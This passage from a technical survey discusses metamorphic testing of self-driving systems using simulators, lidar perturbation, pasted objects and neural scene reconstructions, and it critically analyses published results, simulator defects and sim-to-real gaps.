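Baresi and colleagues used a simulator for the road and the physics, then repainted its camera frames. A tester can instead change the simulated scene, for example by switching on fog, lowering the sun, parking a lorry at the kerb or giving a pedestrian dark clothes. The simulator then regenerates the data from every sensor, and the tester compares the detections, or the car's path, before and after. Changing the scene removes most of the doubt about whether a transformation has redrawn a bend or lost a van. But a fault in the simulator can also cause a violation.

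### What rendering the scene again preserves

A simulator's scene data include the shape and position of each object and the direction of the light. A tester can lower the sun by changing one number, without altering the road. With the sun 45 degrees above the horizon, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow 1.5 metres long. At 10 degrees the shadow is about 8.5 metres long and may fall across the next lane. The simulator calculates the new shadow of every object, whereas an image editor has to estimate it.

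To add a parked lorry to a photograph, the editor must match the lorry's size to its distance, draw its shadow and decide what it hides. If the test also uses a lidar recording, that recording still contains points from the wall behind, as if the laser had passed through the lorry. A system that combines camera and lidar data may then fail because its inputs contradict each other. In a simulator, the lorry blocks both light and laser pulses. The simulator also computes which objects the lorry hides, so the tester can stop requiring the system to detect a pedestrian behind it.

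A weather setting may affect only part of the simulation. Fog may turn the camera image grey without changing the lidar data, and rain may darken the asphalt without making it slippery. The tester has to check which sensors and physical properties each setting affects.

Researchers at a Fraunhofer software centre in Maryland tested drone software in simulation. Their relation required a drone to behave the same way after they rotated the scene, but at some angles it had trouble landing. They had rotated the objects but not the sun, so a shadow now fell on the landing pad, a change not covered by the relation. The failure was still informative because real landing pads can be in shadow too, and the researchers switched to a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light.

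### Random lidar points around Baidu's car

Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by changing the sensor data directly rather than through a simulated scene. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test revealed previously unknown bugs in Apollo's object detection.

Apollo uses a map to discard lidar points outside the roads and junctions where the car can drive. A neural network then detects obstacles from the remaining points. Zhou and Sun's relation says that extra points outside this region must not make an obstacle inside it disappear. If O is the set of obstacles found in the original frame and O′ the set found in the altered one, then:

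O ⊆ O′

They ran three experiments, each with 1,000 frames drawn at random from Baidu's own recordings. They added 10, 100 or 1,000 random points outside the region in each frame and ran the software on both the original and the altered frame, for 6,000 runs in all.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles than before |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 |

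A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was under 1% of the total. In one frame, a pedestrian was no longer detected after 10 points were added. Baidu's engineers confirmed that this could happen and suggested further training.

Zhou and Sun kept the test simple by comparing only the number of obstacles. The test therefore misses cases where a car disappears and a phantom object appears elsewhere. It also reports a violation when the extra points remove a phantom found in the original frame, even though the second output is better.

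Zhou and Sun suggest that the added points could represent particles in the air or sensor noise, but few of the altered frames can match a physical scene. A lidar sends its pulses in fixed directions, and an insect 100 metres away would reflect a pulse that would otherwise have hit the wall behind it. The insect would therefore move a point in the recording instead of adding one. Zhou and Sun also chose each point's height at random between the lowest and highest in the frame, so some points probably lie behind walls, where no pulse could reach.

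The violations are still evidence of a defect, because Baidu's specification says points outside the region are not used to detect obstacles inside it. But the 33.5% does not estimate how often dust or insects would hide an obstacle on the road. A scene-level version of the test would put particles into the simulated air and trace each pulse to the first thing it hits.

### Twenty-eight defects, all in the simulator

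*Validating Autonomous Driving*, Yifan Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, describes scene-level tests of the Chinese carmaker NIO's automatic parking function in the company's own simulator. Testers made changes that should not matter, such as moving an obstacle out of the car's way or rotating the car and the parking space together. They also combined two scenes in which parking failed and checked that it still failed for the same reason.

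The testers wrote 36 relations. They used five only to correct their understanding of the system and turned the other 31 into tests. Twelve of the 31 were violated. The work exposed 28 defects, all in the simulator rather than the parking function. Other testing methods had found only three of them.

One defect involved a wall 8 metres long and 0.1 metres thick, standing behind a parking space at an angle of 47 degrees. The simulator passed it to the driving software as a block that stuck out into the space, and the car made an emergency stop. If the block was the smallest axis-aligned box that could contain the wall, it measured about 5.5 by 5.9 metres. A tester who saw only the emergency stop could easily have blamed the parking function.

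Another test used a space with a pole at each corner, too narrow for the car, and the function correctly gave up because the car was blocked. When the testers removed the diagonal poles, it gave up for a different reason, after shifting gears repeatedly. This relation was doubtful, since removing those poles probably also removed the narrow gap. The developers still confirmed that the simulator handled the poles wrongly, and corrected it.

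Simulator faults can also hide failures. In one emergency-braking test, the car did not stop in time for a pedestrian, but the simulator's final report showed no collision.

When a relation was violated, the testers first checked whether the relation was right by consulting the specification or experienced colleagues. They then had to ask both development teams whether the fault lay in the simulator or the driving software, which took time. They treated a fault as unconfirmed until someone had reproduced it. One of the main users of this procedure estimated that it cut the average time between discovered bugs from six days to two.

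Zhang gives two reasons why none of the defects was in the parking function. Simulated sensor signals are more likely to be wrong than the function is, and the function's developers prioritize bugs found on real roads, partly because simulators had raised false alarms before. The second reason suggests the developers may have overlooked some genuine faults in the function.

### Four defects in CARLA

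Zhang then tested the CARLA simulator without a separate driving system, so that any confirmed fault had to be CARLA's. A customised version of ChatGPT proposed relations and Zhang refined them. The tests found four defects in version 0.9.13 and its companion program for running scenarios:

- CARLA is supposed to refuse to place a vehicle where it would overlap another, but it accepted one that overlapped from above, and then a third.
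- CARLA's autopilot ran a red light when the car started within a certain range of the stop line. It slowed to about 6 km/h, crossed the line and accelerated, because the software stops applying the red light to a car that has passed the line. When the car started closer to the light, it stopped correctly.
- A check on the car's maximum speed compared the limit with the current speed instead of the highest speed reached. A car that had broken the limit could still pass.
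- A cyclist who should set off when the car comes near sometimes started a second or two late when the same scenario ran repeatedly. In one run the car waited for the cyclist, and in others it hit the cyclist.

The faulty speed check would make tests pass when they should fail. The late cyclist could produce a false report in any weather test. If the tester runs the scene once in sunshine and once in rain, and the cyclist is late only in the rain, the rain seems to have caused the collision.

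### Comparing two altered scenes

Some simulator faults matter less in a metamorphic test, because both versions of the scene come from the same simulator. If the simulated road texture shifts the steering angle one degree to the left in both clear weather and fog, it does not affect the difference between the two outputs.

Liu and colleagues use a similar comparison on recorded images. Earlier relations compared an original photograph with a copy to which software had added a red car or rain. Liu and colleagues instead compare the red car with a blue one, or light rain with heavy rain. Both images contain an edit, so traces of the editing are less likely to explain a difference in output. They defined 75 such relations in 18 groups and used them to test Chauffeur, Rambo and Autumn on 5,615 Udacity images.

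Changing the car ahead from red to blue violated the relation in 36.0% of cases for Chauffeur, but in about 5% of cases or fewer for the other two models. Rambo reacted most to rain, with violations in 35.3% of cases when light rain became medium and 51.5% when it became heavy.

These rates depend heavily on the tolerance, as the table shows for Chauffeur's average over all relations. The paper applies its threshold to half the difference between two outputs, so the second column assumes Udacity's scale of 25 degrees per unit and a relation that requires the same steering.

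| Threshold | Difference in steering angle | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5° | 37.8% |
| 0.02 (default) | 1° | 22.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.5° | 7.3% |
| 0.2 | 10° | 0.4% |

Almost nothing is left at 10 degrees, the smallest tolerance in the DeepRoad experiments. The published formulas for changes of colour and weather also contradict the paper's discussion. The paper prints the condition it defines for relations that require a large change in steering, but the discussion treats a large change as the failure.

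The method would suit a simulator well, because a tester could render the same car while increasing the rain in small steps. The tester could then find the rain level at which the system's behaviour changes, without pasting in any objects.

### Runs that differ by chance

Zhang's late cyclist is an example of a wider problem. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA runs varied significantly even with the same starting conditions and events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of their CARLA driving scenarios potentially flaky, meaning that the results could change from run to run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and the timing of parallel processes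 as possible causes.

Slight changes in the starting conditions can also make a traffic scenario unfold quite differently, as Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *From Particles to Perils*. A relation that compares whole paths therefore needs a tolerance larger than the difference between identical runs. If the car's position in its lane varies by 20 centimetres between identical runs, a shift of 15 centimetres in fog is not evidence that the fog affected the car.

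Suppose a car leaves the road in 10% of runs of a scene, in clear weather and in fog alike. A tester who runs each version once has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of seeing the car stay on the road in clear weather and leave it in fog. Over 1,000 such scenes, the tester would wrongly attribute about 90 failures to fog.

Now suppose the tester runs each version ten times, and the car succeeds in all ten clear runs but fails in four of the foggy ones. If fog had no effect, the four failures would be spread at random over the 20 runs. The chance that all four would fall among the foggy runs is:

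C(10,4) / C(20,4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 4%

With three failures instead of four, the chance is about 11%, which is too high to conclude that the fog caused them. Even at 4%, a tester who tries hundreds of scenes can expect some false alarms, so it is sensible to repeat each suspicious scene with a fresh set of runs.

Some testers discard flaky scenes instead, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% of its tests that gave changing results. This keeps the data clean, but a car that fails a scene half the time may be close to its limits there, which is useful to know.

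*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators, on the reasoning that results on which they agree are less likely to be flaky. Agreement also makes it less likely that a fault in one simulator caused the result, but it doesn't rule out an error shared by both, such as tyres that grip too well. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' simulated drives through fog, discarding results on which the simulators disagreed would have removed at least 18 of the 23 failures in Udacity's simulator.

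### A model car and its digital twin

A failure that recurs in every simulated run may still not happen in reality. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured this gap using a real 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a simulated copy of both. They matched the position, lens settings and frame rate of the real and simulated cameras. They trained three driving models, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, separately for each environment, and all six resulting models drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

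They then altered the camera frames during driving with 19 effects, such as fog, blur and brightness, at five strengths. Testing every combination with three models in two environments took 570 laps. Another 72 laps used adversarial patterns designed to mislead the models. Because the effects were image edits in both environments, the study measures how the two cars and their camera images differ, not how realistic the simulated weather is.

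In 58% of the 285 pairs of laps with ordinary effects, the outcome was equally severe in both environments. It was worse for the real car in 27% and worse for the simulated one in 15%. A tester mainly wants to know whether a pass or a failure carries over, and the published tables allow a reconstruction:

| | Real car stayed on the track | Real car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car stayed on the track | 61 | 25 |
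| Simulated car left the track | 18 | 181 |

(The paper gives the number of clean simulated laps as 86 in one place and 88 in another. The reconstruction uses 86.)

Of the 199 simulated failures, 181 (91%) also happened on the real car. The real car failed in 72% of all these laps, so a simulated failure was useful evidence, but weaker than the 91% suggests. A simulated pass was less dependable, since the real car failed in 25 of those 86 cases (29%). Each pair has only one lap in each environment, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

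The adversarial patterns, by contrast, caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated laps but only 22 of 36 real ones, and none did more harm on the real track than in simulation. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images weakens such patterns. Results from the plain CARLA copy of a Munich street in the Cam2Sim study were also too pessimistic.

On the unaltered track, the distributions of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and the real car, but the cars took different paths, so comparing steering angles alone would have missed the gap. Stocco and colleagues suspect that camera noise, delays in the mechanical parts, friction and battery voltage caused the difference. They also looked at which of the 86 laps that passed in simulation were worth repeating on the real car. Repeating only the 42 on which the model had been least certain would still have caught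 21 of the 25 failures that simulation had missed.

### What approval rules ask of a simulator

Regulators accept simulated tests as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, bases credibility on five properties: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle's design domain. The manufacturer must verify the software, examine how sensitive the results are to the inputs, compare the results with real measurements, and describe the remaining uncertainty.

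UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to demonstrate the scope of the simulation tool, its validity for the scenario concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests.

Both sets of rules tie a simulator's credibility to the purpose it is used for, and the model-car results illustrate why. With reduced image resolution, the simulated car completed 30 of 45 laps cleanly and the real car 35. With changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 cleanly and the real car 7. This simulator would be a reasonable substitute for the real car in the first kind of test but a poor one in the second. A manufacturer relying on simulated fog tests would likewise need physical tests in fog, because a close match on a clear day does not show that the simulator reproduces the effect of fog.

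## Object insertion and new viewpoints in reconstructed real scenes

Simulated scenes are easy to edit, but someone has to model their streets, and their images differ from those of a real camera. Some testers therefore edit recordings of real drives instead. Some paste new cars and people into the recorded frames. Others rebuild the recorded street as a 3D model, move the cars or the camera inside it, and calculate what the sensors would have recorded. Either way, software has to supply things the recording lacks, such as a pasted car's shadow or the far side of a van, and a mistake there can cause a false failure report.

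### Pasting cars and people into photographs

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, altered Cityscapes photographs by recolouring a car, adding a car or adding a person. The software edits each photograph's per-pixel labels together with the image. The pixels under a new car become "car", and the rest keep their labels. The metamorphic relation is that a segmentation network's output should change in the same way as the labels.

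The new car is cut out of another photograph in the collection and pasted at the same pixel position, so it can easily appear to float above the road. For example, if the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the wheels of a car 20 metres ahead appear 1.5 · 1,000 / 20 = 75 pixels below the horizon. If the horizon in the new photograph is 45 pixels lower, the pasted wheels are only 30 pixels below it. The wheels of a car 50 metres away would appear there, but the cut-out is two and a half times too large for that distance. Its size fits a car 20 metres away with its wheels 0.9 metres above the road.

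The software makes three checks to prevent such images. The vanishing points of the two photographs, where the lines of the road meet, must lie in the same quarter of the image. The lower left corner of the cut-out must land on the road, and the cut-out's median brightness must be within about 2% of that of the area it covers. The vanishing-point check is loose, because two points in the same quarter can still be hundreds of pixels apart. The software has no depth information, so it once pasted a car on top of a person walking a dog. It also adds no shadows.

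Woodlief and colleagues made 150,000 images, 50,000 for each kind of change, and ran five segmentation networks on them. They counted a failure when the share of correctly labelled pixels fell by at least one percentage point compared with the original image. Of the 1,210 failures, 877 came from added cars, 280 from added people and 53 from recoloured cars. In one failure, an added person hid part of a bus, and the network labelled the bus as a train.

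The three authors inspected every image that caused a fall of five points or more, and a 10% sample of the rest. They counted a failure as a false positive if any of them thought the image could not show a real scene.

| Network | False positives, fall of 1–5 points | Fall of 5–10 points | Fall of over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 11% | 67% | 50% |
| EfficientPS | 43% | 47% | 53% |
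| DecoupleSegNet | 38% | 75% | no failures |
| SDCNet | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 28% | 67% | no failures |

For four of the five networks, failures in the middle group were more often false than smaller ones. Woodlief and colleagues suggest that developers can use the size of the fall to decide which failures to examine first, but developers would then often start with the most doubtful images. A car at the wrong scale, or on top of another object, probably disturbs more of the output than a well-placed one. Some of the percentages are based on few images, since only 20 failures exceeded ten points.

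The false positives also affect comparisons between networks. EfficientPS had 477 failures and NVIDIA's network had 211, a ratio of 2.3. If the false positive rates for small falls applied to all the failures, about 270 and 190 would be genuine, a ratio of about 1.4. This estimate is rough because the sample for NVIDIA's network contained only about 20 images.

Woodlief and colleagues tried to train another network to reject impossible images. After training on more than 48,000 images, it could distinguish edited photographs from unedited ones, but not possible scenes from impossible ones. Sorting the edited images by hand would have provided better training examples but required too much labor.

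### Rendering one car for camera and lidar

A system that combines a camera with lidar needs the new car in both recordings, with the same position and size. *MultiTest* starts from 3D models of 1,674 cars and real recordings from KITTI, and adds a car as follows:

- A network picks out the lidar points that belong to the road. The software builds a surface from them and chooses a position and heading on it. Earlier tools fitted a flat plane, which could include pavements and the strip between carriageways.
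- It rejects the position if a box around the new car would contain any existing lidar points, which would mean a collision.
- It renders the car with a virtual camera and a virtual lidar that have the settings of the real sensors. The virtual lidar traces each pulse to the first surface it hits, drops some points at random and adds measurement noise.
- It removes the lidar points that the new car would hide, and lets the car cover only those parts of the image that are further away.
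- A further network adjusts the car's colours to suit the photograph. The paper describes no step that casts the car's shadow on the road.

The paper compares this procedure with simpler ones on 200 KITTI recordings. The image distance is the Fréchet inception distance, and the lidar distance is its counterpart for lidar data. Lower is better for both. The last column gives the average overlap between the car's outline in the image and the outline of its lidar points projected into the image, where 1 is perfect.

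| Method | Image distance | Lidar distance | Agreement between sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste, random position | 106 | 148 | 0.31 |
| Cut and paste, checked position | 108 | 116 | 0.30 |
| Rendered car, random position | 91 | 111 | 0.83 |
| An image tool and a lidar tool combined | 66 | 134 | 0.01 |
| Full procedure | 87 | 89 | 0.82 |

None of these numbers is enough by itself. Combining two single-sensor tools gives the best image distance, although the resulting camera and lidar data show almost unrelated cars. Those tools insert one car, whereas the full procedure may insert three, and its image distance falls to 63 when it inserts only one. Placing a rendered car at random gives the best agreement between sensors, because even a car parked across a pavement can look the same to both. Two hundred images are also very few for estimating a Fréchet distance.

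Sixteen people ranked the four pasting and rendering methods and preferred the full procedure on all three criteria: how the image looked, how the lidar data looked, and how well the two matched. They ranked only edited recordings, so the ranking doesn't measure how close the full procedure comes to a real recording.

The tool searches for insertions that make the detector worse, trying up to five positions for each car and keeping one that raises a score for missed, invented and misplaced objects. On average, the search lowered the accuracy of four 3D object detectors by 22.8 points, compared with 9.0 points for random insertion. Searching for failures can favour positions where the rendering is poor, and the paper does not report how many of the failures were false. The rule for hidden objects adds some doubt, because the detector is still expected to find an existing car unless the new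 car covers more than 90% of it.

Retraining on some of the generated recordings raised accuracy by 24% on average, but, as with DeepTest, the same procedure produced both the training and test recordings.

Object insertion also works for objects that a detector was not trained on. *LiDARsim* (2020) placed models of animals and construction objects in lidar scenes and produced 20,000 sweeps to test whether a system would recognise the inserted objects as unknown.

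### Rebuilding a recorded drive in 3D

Pasting leaves the camera where it was. If the tester wants to see the street from the next lane, or to move a recorded car to another place, software has to produce views that no camera recorded. Neural scene reconstruction does this in six steps:

1. Collect the camera images, the lidar data, the position of the sensors at every moment, and a 3D box around each moving object in each frame.
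2. Set up a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that gives the opacity and colour of any point in space, seen from any direction.
3. Render each pixel by following a ray from the camera into the scene and combining the colours of points along it.
4. Compare the rendered images with the recorded ones and adjust the network until they match. The lidar distances help to put surfaces in the right place.
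5. Give each moving object a model of its own, tied to its box, so that the remaining model contains only the static background.
6. Move, delete or add boxes, or move the sensors, and render the scene again.

The rendering in step 3 uses the formula

C = Σ wᵢ·cᵢ, with wᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − α₁) · … · (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point on the ray, αᵢ its opacity and wᵢ its weight. If three points at 10, 20 and 21 metres have opacities of 0, 0.6 and 1, their weights are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The pixel takes 60% of its colour from the point at 20 metres and 40% from the one behind it. The same weights give a simulated lidar distance of 0.6 · 20 + 0.4 · 21 = 20.4 metres.

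*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds such a model from a single eight-second drive recording. One network produces lists of numbers instead of colours, and another turns these into the final image. *NeuRAD* (Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to cars with cameras on all sides and models the sensors in more detail. For example, a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres during a lidar sweep that takes a tenth of a second, so NeuRAD gives each ray its own time and starting point. It also learns which pulses return no signal, as often happens with glass and wet roads.

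*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes methods that learn to separate a static scene from its moving parts without manual labels such as bounding boxes.

Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large set of translucent blobs, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back with the same weights. This is usually much faster than following a ray for every pixel, which matters in a closed-loop test because every step needs new frames. The simulator *SimULi* (2025) renders lidar and camera data in real time.

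### Where the reconstruction has to guess

The recorded images constrain the model only along the recording car's path. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out in *LidaRF* that cameras on a street move almost in a straight line and, at higher speeds, take fewer pictures of each spot. Both make the reconstruction worse. A simulated lane change also needs views from off that line. A model with the wrong distance for a kerb can still reproduce every recorded frame fairly well, but draw the kerb in the wrong place when the viewpoint moves two metres to the side.

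If the camera saw a car only from behind and from the right, the recording doesn't show its left side. UniSim fills in that side using a model of what vehicles generally look like, and assumes that a vehicle's two sides are mirror images. The symmetry assumption is reasonable for bodywork, but if the left door was actually open, the reconstruction will show it closed.

Most reconstructions also treat each moving object as rigid. This suits cars but not pedestrians, whose arms and legs move relative to their bodies. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, name this as a limitation of NeuRAD, and Yang and colleagues leave objects with moving parts to future work.

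Lighting is harder because the network stores the colours as the camera saw them. If a tester moves a car from the shade of a building into the sun, the car stays dark. A parked car's shadow lies mostly outside its box, so the shadow belongs to the background and stays where it was when the car moves. A simulator with a model of the sun would recalculate the car's colours and its shadow. Yang and colleagues also leave changes of lighting and weather to future work. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) notes that NeRFs struggle with recordings in which the weather or light varies, although one extension stores an appearance code for each image, which also gives some control over the light.

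Simulated lidar can also place points in empty space at the edges of objects. If half the weight on a ray falls on a car 20 metres away and half on a wall at 40 metres, the formula gives a point at 30 metres. UniSim's simulated lidar had a median distance error of 0.10 metres, but the median does not show how large the worst errors were, and Yang and colleagues excluded the 5% of rays with the largest errors at each step of the fitting.

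### The same detectors on real and reconstructed frames

Lindström and colleagues took perception models trained on real images and ran them on real and reconstructed versions of the same frames. They used NeuRAD to reconstruct 111 daytime scenes from nuScenes, leaving out heavy rain and darkness because no method for driving data could then handle spray and lens flare. They built the reconstructions without the test frames but with neighbouring frames from the same drive, so the test viewpoints were close to recorded ones.

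Three of the models detect objects in 3D from camera images, and MapTRv2 draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings. The accuracy score is higher when a model finds more of the real objects and reports fewer that aren't there, and 100 is perfect. To measure agreement, Lindström and colleagues treated the detections on real frames as the truth and scored the detections on reconstructed frames against them, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores.

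| Model | Accuracy, real frames | Accuracy, reconstructed frames | Fall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 16% | 71.8 |

Nobody had edited these scenes, so the drops in accuracy come from the reconstruction and how each model reacts to it. PETR and BEVFormer were equally accurate on real frames, but BEVFormer was almost nine points ahead on reconstructed ones. A tester who compared them only on reconstructed scenes would wrongly conclude that PETR is a much weaker detector. Agreement was also lower for distant objects.

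Yang and colleagues found a much smaller gap with UniSim. BEVFormer scored 40.9 on real frames and 40.2 on reconstructed ones. The two results are hard to compare, because UniSim's test used only 24 short recordings from one front camera, while nuScenes has several cameras of lower resolution. A tester therefore has to measure the gap for their own detector, cameras and streets. In a separate comparison of whole driving systems, detections on real and reconstructed frames had an agreement of 0.82 out of 1, and the planned paths differed by 6.09, presumably metres, after five seconds. The average score can therefore stay almost the same even when many individual detections and plans differ.

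The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) counts 40 studies of camera perception, 17 of lidar and 7 of radar, so there is less evidence for systems that rely on lidar or radar.

Lindström and colleagues then moved the viewpoint sideways, checking by hand that the new positions were not inside other vehicles or buildings. The table shows agreement for detectors that they had trained further on images with NeRF-like flaws, since these detectors had handled reconstructed frames best.

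| Viewpoint | FCOS3D | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | 61.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |
| 1 metre to the side | 42.6 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| 2 metres to the side | 39.7 | 53.8 | 59.5 |

No real images exist for the shifted views, so they moved the detections from the real frames by the same distance and compared them with the detections in the shifted views. This is a metamorphic relation, in which moving the camera 2 metres left should move every detection 2 metres right. However, the measure can match two detections whose centres are up to 2 metres apart, so a detector that ignored a 1-metre shift would lose only the part of its score that depends on position errors.

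In tests by Yang and colleagues, detection accuracy with UniSim fell from 40.2 to 37.0 when the viewpoint shifted by 2 metres. With an older method, it fell from 36.9 to 30.3.

### A car moved 2 metres sideways

Take a reconstructed scene in which a car is driving in the lane to the left. A tester moves it 2 metres to the right, towards the lane of the system under test, and leaves everything else as it was. The detector should now report the car 2 metres further right, with the same size and heading:

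|p(edited) − p(source) − 2| ≤ ε

Here p is the reported sideways position in metres, increasing to the right. Detections of other objects should stay the same unless the moved car now hides them.

The source input can be the real frame or the unedited reconstruction, and the choice can decide whether the relation holds. Suppose an edit should move the car 2 metres to the right in the detector's output. The detector puts the car 3.4 metres to the left on the real frame, 3.1 metres on the unedited reconstruction, and 1.0 metre on the edited one. If the source is the real frame, the car should be at 1.4 metres, so the error is 0.4. If the source is the unedited reconstruction, it should be at 1.1 metres, so the error is 0.1. With ε = 0.25, the relation fails for the real frame and holds for the unedited reconstruction.

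The difference of 0.3 metres is the reconstruction baseline, the amount by which the output changes when the software rebuilds the scene and nobody edits it:

total deviation = deviation caused by the edit + reconstruction baseline

In the example, the move to the right explains only 0.1 of the 0.4 metres. The other 0.3 metres may come from the detector being slightly wrong on the real frame or on the reconstruction. The unedited reconstruction is therefore a fairer source input than the real frame. Liu and colleagues used the same idea when they compared two altered scenes, with red and blue cars.

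A detector can pass the relation and still get the position wrong. A camera-only detector that places every car 10% too far away reports a 2-metre move as 2.2 metres. It passes with ε = 0.25, although it places a car that is 40 metres away at 44 metres.

Missed cars need to be compared case by case, because a missing detection has no position to subtract. If a detector finds 1,000 cars on the real frames, misses 150 of them on the unedited reconstructions and misses 220 after the edit, subtracting gives 70 additional misses. But the detector may have regained 25 of the 150 after the edit, in which case it lost 95 of the 850 cars it had found in both earlier versions, and those 95 are the ones to examine. Some of the 25 regained cars are also informative, because they show how close many of these cases are to the detector's limit.

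### Errors that the baseline leaves out

The baseline measures the reconstruction at its best, because the software fitted it to images from nearly the same viewpoints. Editing the scene can add new errors. The moved car may show a side that the camera never saw, leave its shadow in the old lane and uncover road that the software has to fill in. The unedited reconstruction has none of these errors, so subtracting the baseline doesn't remove their effect, and the failures they cause are counted as the detector's.

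The drop that remains after subtracting the baseline can be large for shifted viewpoints. BEVFormer's agreement was 77.4 on the recorded path, 22.6 points below perfect, and fell another 17.9 points when the camera moved 2 metres. Those 17.9 points may come from poorer images, from a view that is harder even for a real camera, or from a weakness of the detector. Lindström and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate these causes.

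One of their experiments partly separates them. They turned the simulated car on the spot and ran MapTRv2 on the new views. On streets away from the training areas, its accuracy fell from 24.6 without rotation to 5.2 at 90 degrees. After additional training on rotated views from other reconstructions, it scored 17.3 at 90 degrees. Both tests at 90 degrees used the same images, so much of the original fall occurred because the model had not been trained enough on such views. Some of the gain may come from learning to ignore the flaws of rotated reconstructions. Accuracy on real frames also rose slightly, from 26.6 to 27.5.

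In another case, they moved the car 2 metres to the left, so that it straddled the edge of the road. MapTRv2 still drew the edge beside the car. Cars in the training data rarely leave the road, and the model apparently relied on that pattern. This looks like a genuine fault, and it matters most when a car has drifted off the road.

Additional controls can narrow down the other errors. For a changed viewpoint, a second recording from the neighbouring lane would supply real images from roughly the shifted position, though the traffic would differ. For an inserted car, the tester can replace a car in the reconstruction with a different reconstructed car, in the same place and facing the same way. If the detector misses the replacement much more often than the original, the insertion is a likely cause. The tester can also move a car by 10 centimetres, which runs the whole editing process but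 leaves the view nearly unchanged.

Image metrics can help decide how far to move the camera. Lindström and colleagues found that the Fréchet inception distance was strongly related to BEVFormer's agreement, and it can be calculated for shifted views, which have no matching real frame. It rose from 52 on the recorded path to 96 at a 2-metre shift. The distance is harder to interpret for rotated views because the content of the images changes. A front camera turned by 90 degrees films house fronts instead of the road, so the score would probably rise even if every image were perfect.

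Lindström and colleagues recommend training the perception models to tolerate the flaws of reconstructions. This reduces the baseline disagreement but also changes the system under test. Training on imitated NeRF images raised PETR's agreement from 55.4 to 67.9, while its accuracy on real frames fell from 38.6 to 31.4. If the deployed model wasn't trained this way, the test results apply to a different model. The loss on real frames is small for some models, such as BEVFormer, which lost less than one point.

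### Driving inside a reconstruction

In a closed-loop test on a reconstructed scene, the simulator renders each frame from wherever the driving system has steered the car. Yang and colleagues showed a system changing lanes to avoid hazards too dangerous to stage, such as a car cutting in and an oncoming car in the wrong lane. They gave examples but no failure rate. NeuroNCAP, a 2024 closed-loop safety test that involved several of the researchers behind NeuRAD, also uses neural reconstructions.

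The quality of the images depends on where the car goes during the test. A system that brakes stays on the recorded path and reaches each point later than the recording car did, so the background remains close to what the cameras saw. A system that swerves into the next lane moves about 3.5 metres to the side, well beyond the 2 metres at which detectors already gave quite different results. UniSim's images had a Fréchet distance from real ones of 75 at 2 metres and 98 at 3 metres, where a higher number means less similar. When a tester wants to judge a swerve, the images are therefore worst during the swerve itself.

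Errors can also compound. If a flaw in the image hides a car for a few frames, the system may steer the wrong way and move further from the recorded path, where the images are even worse. The reconstruction may therefore have caused a crash that follows. The car in the Munich tests strayed from its intended corridor even when its frames were based on photographs of the real street.

A tester can record how far the car was from its original path when the system made its first mistake, then rerun the moments before the mistake with the car kept on that path. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the edited scene from the recorded viewpoint, but finds the same pedestrian from there in the unedited reconstruction, that is fairly strong evidence that the detector is at fault. If it misses the pedestrian only after the car has moved 3 metres sideways, the tester needs real images from that position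 before blaming the detector.
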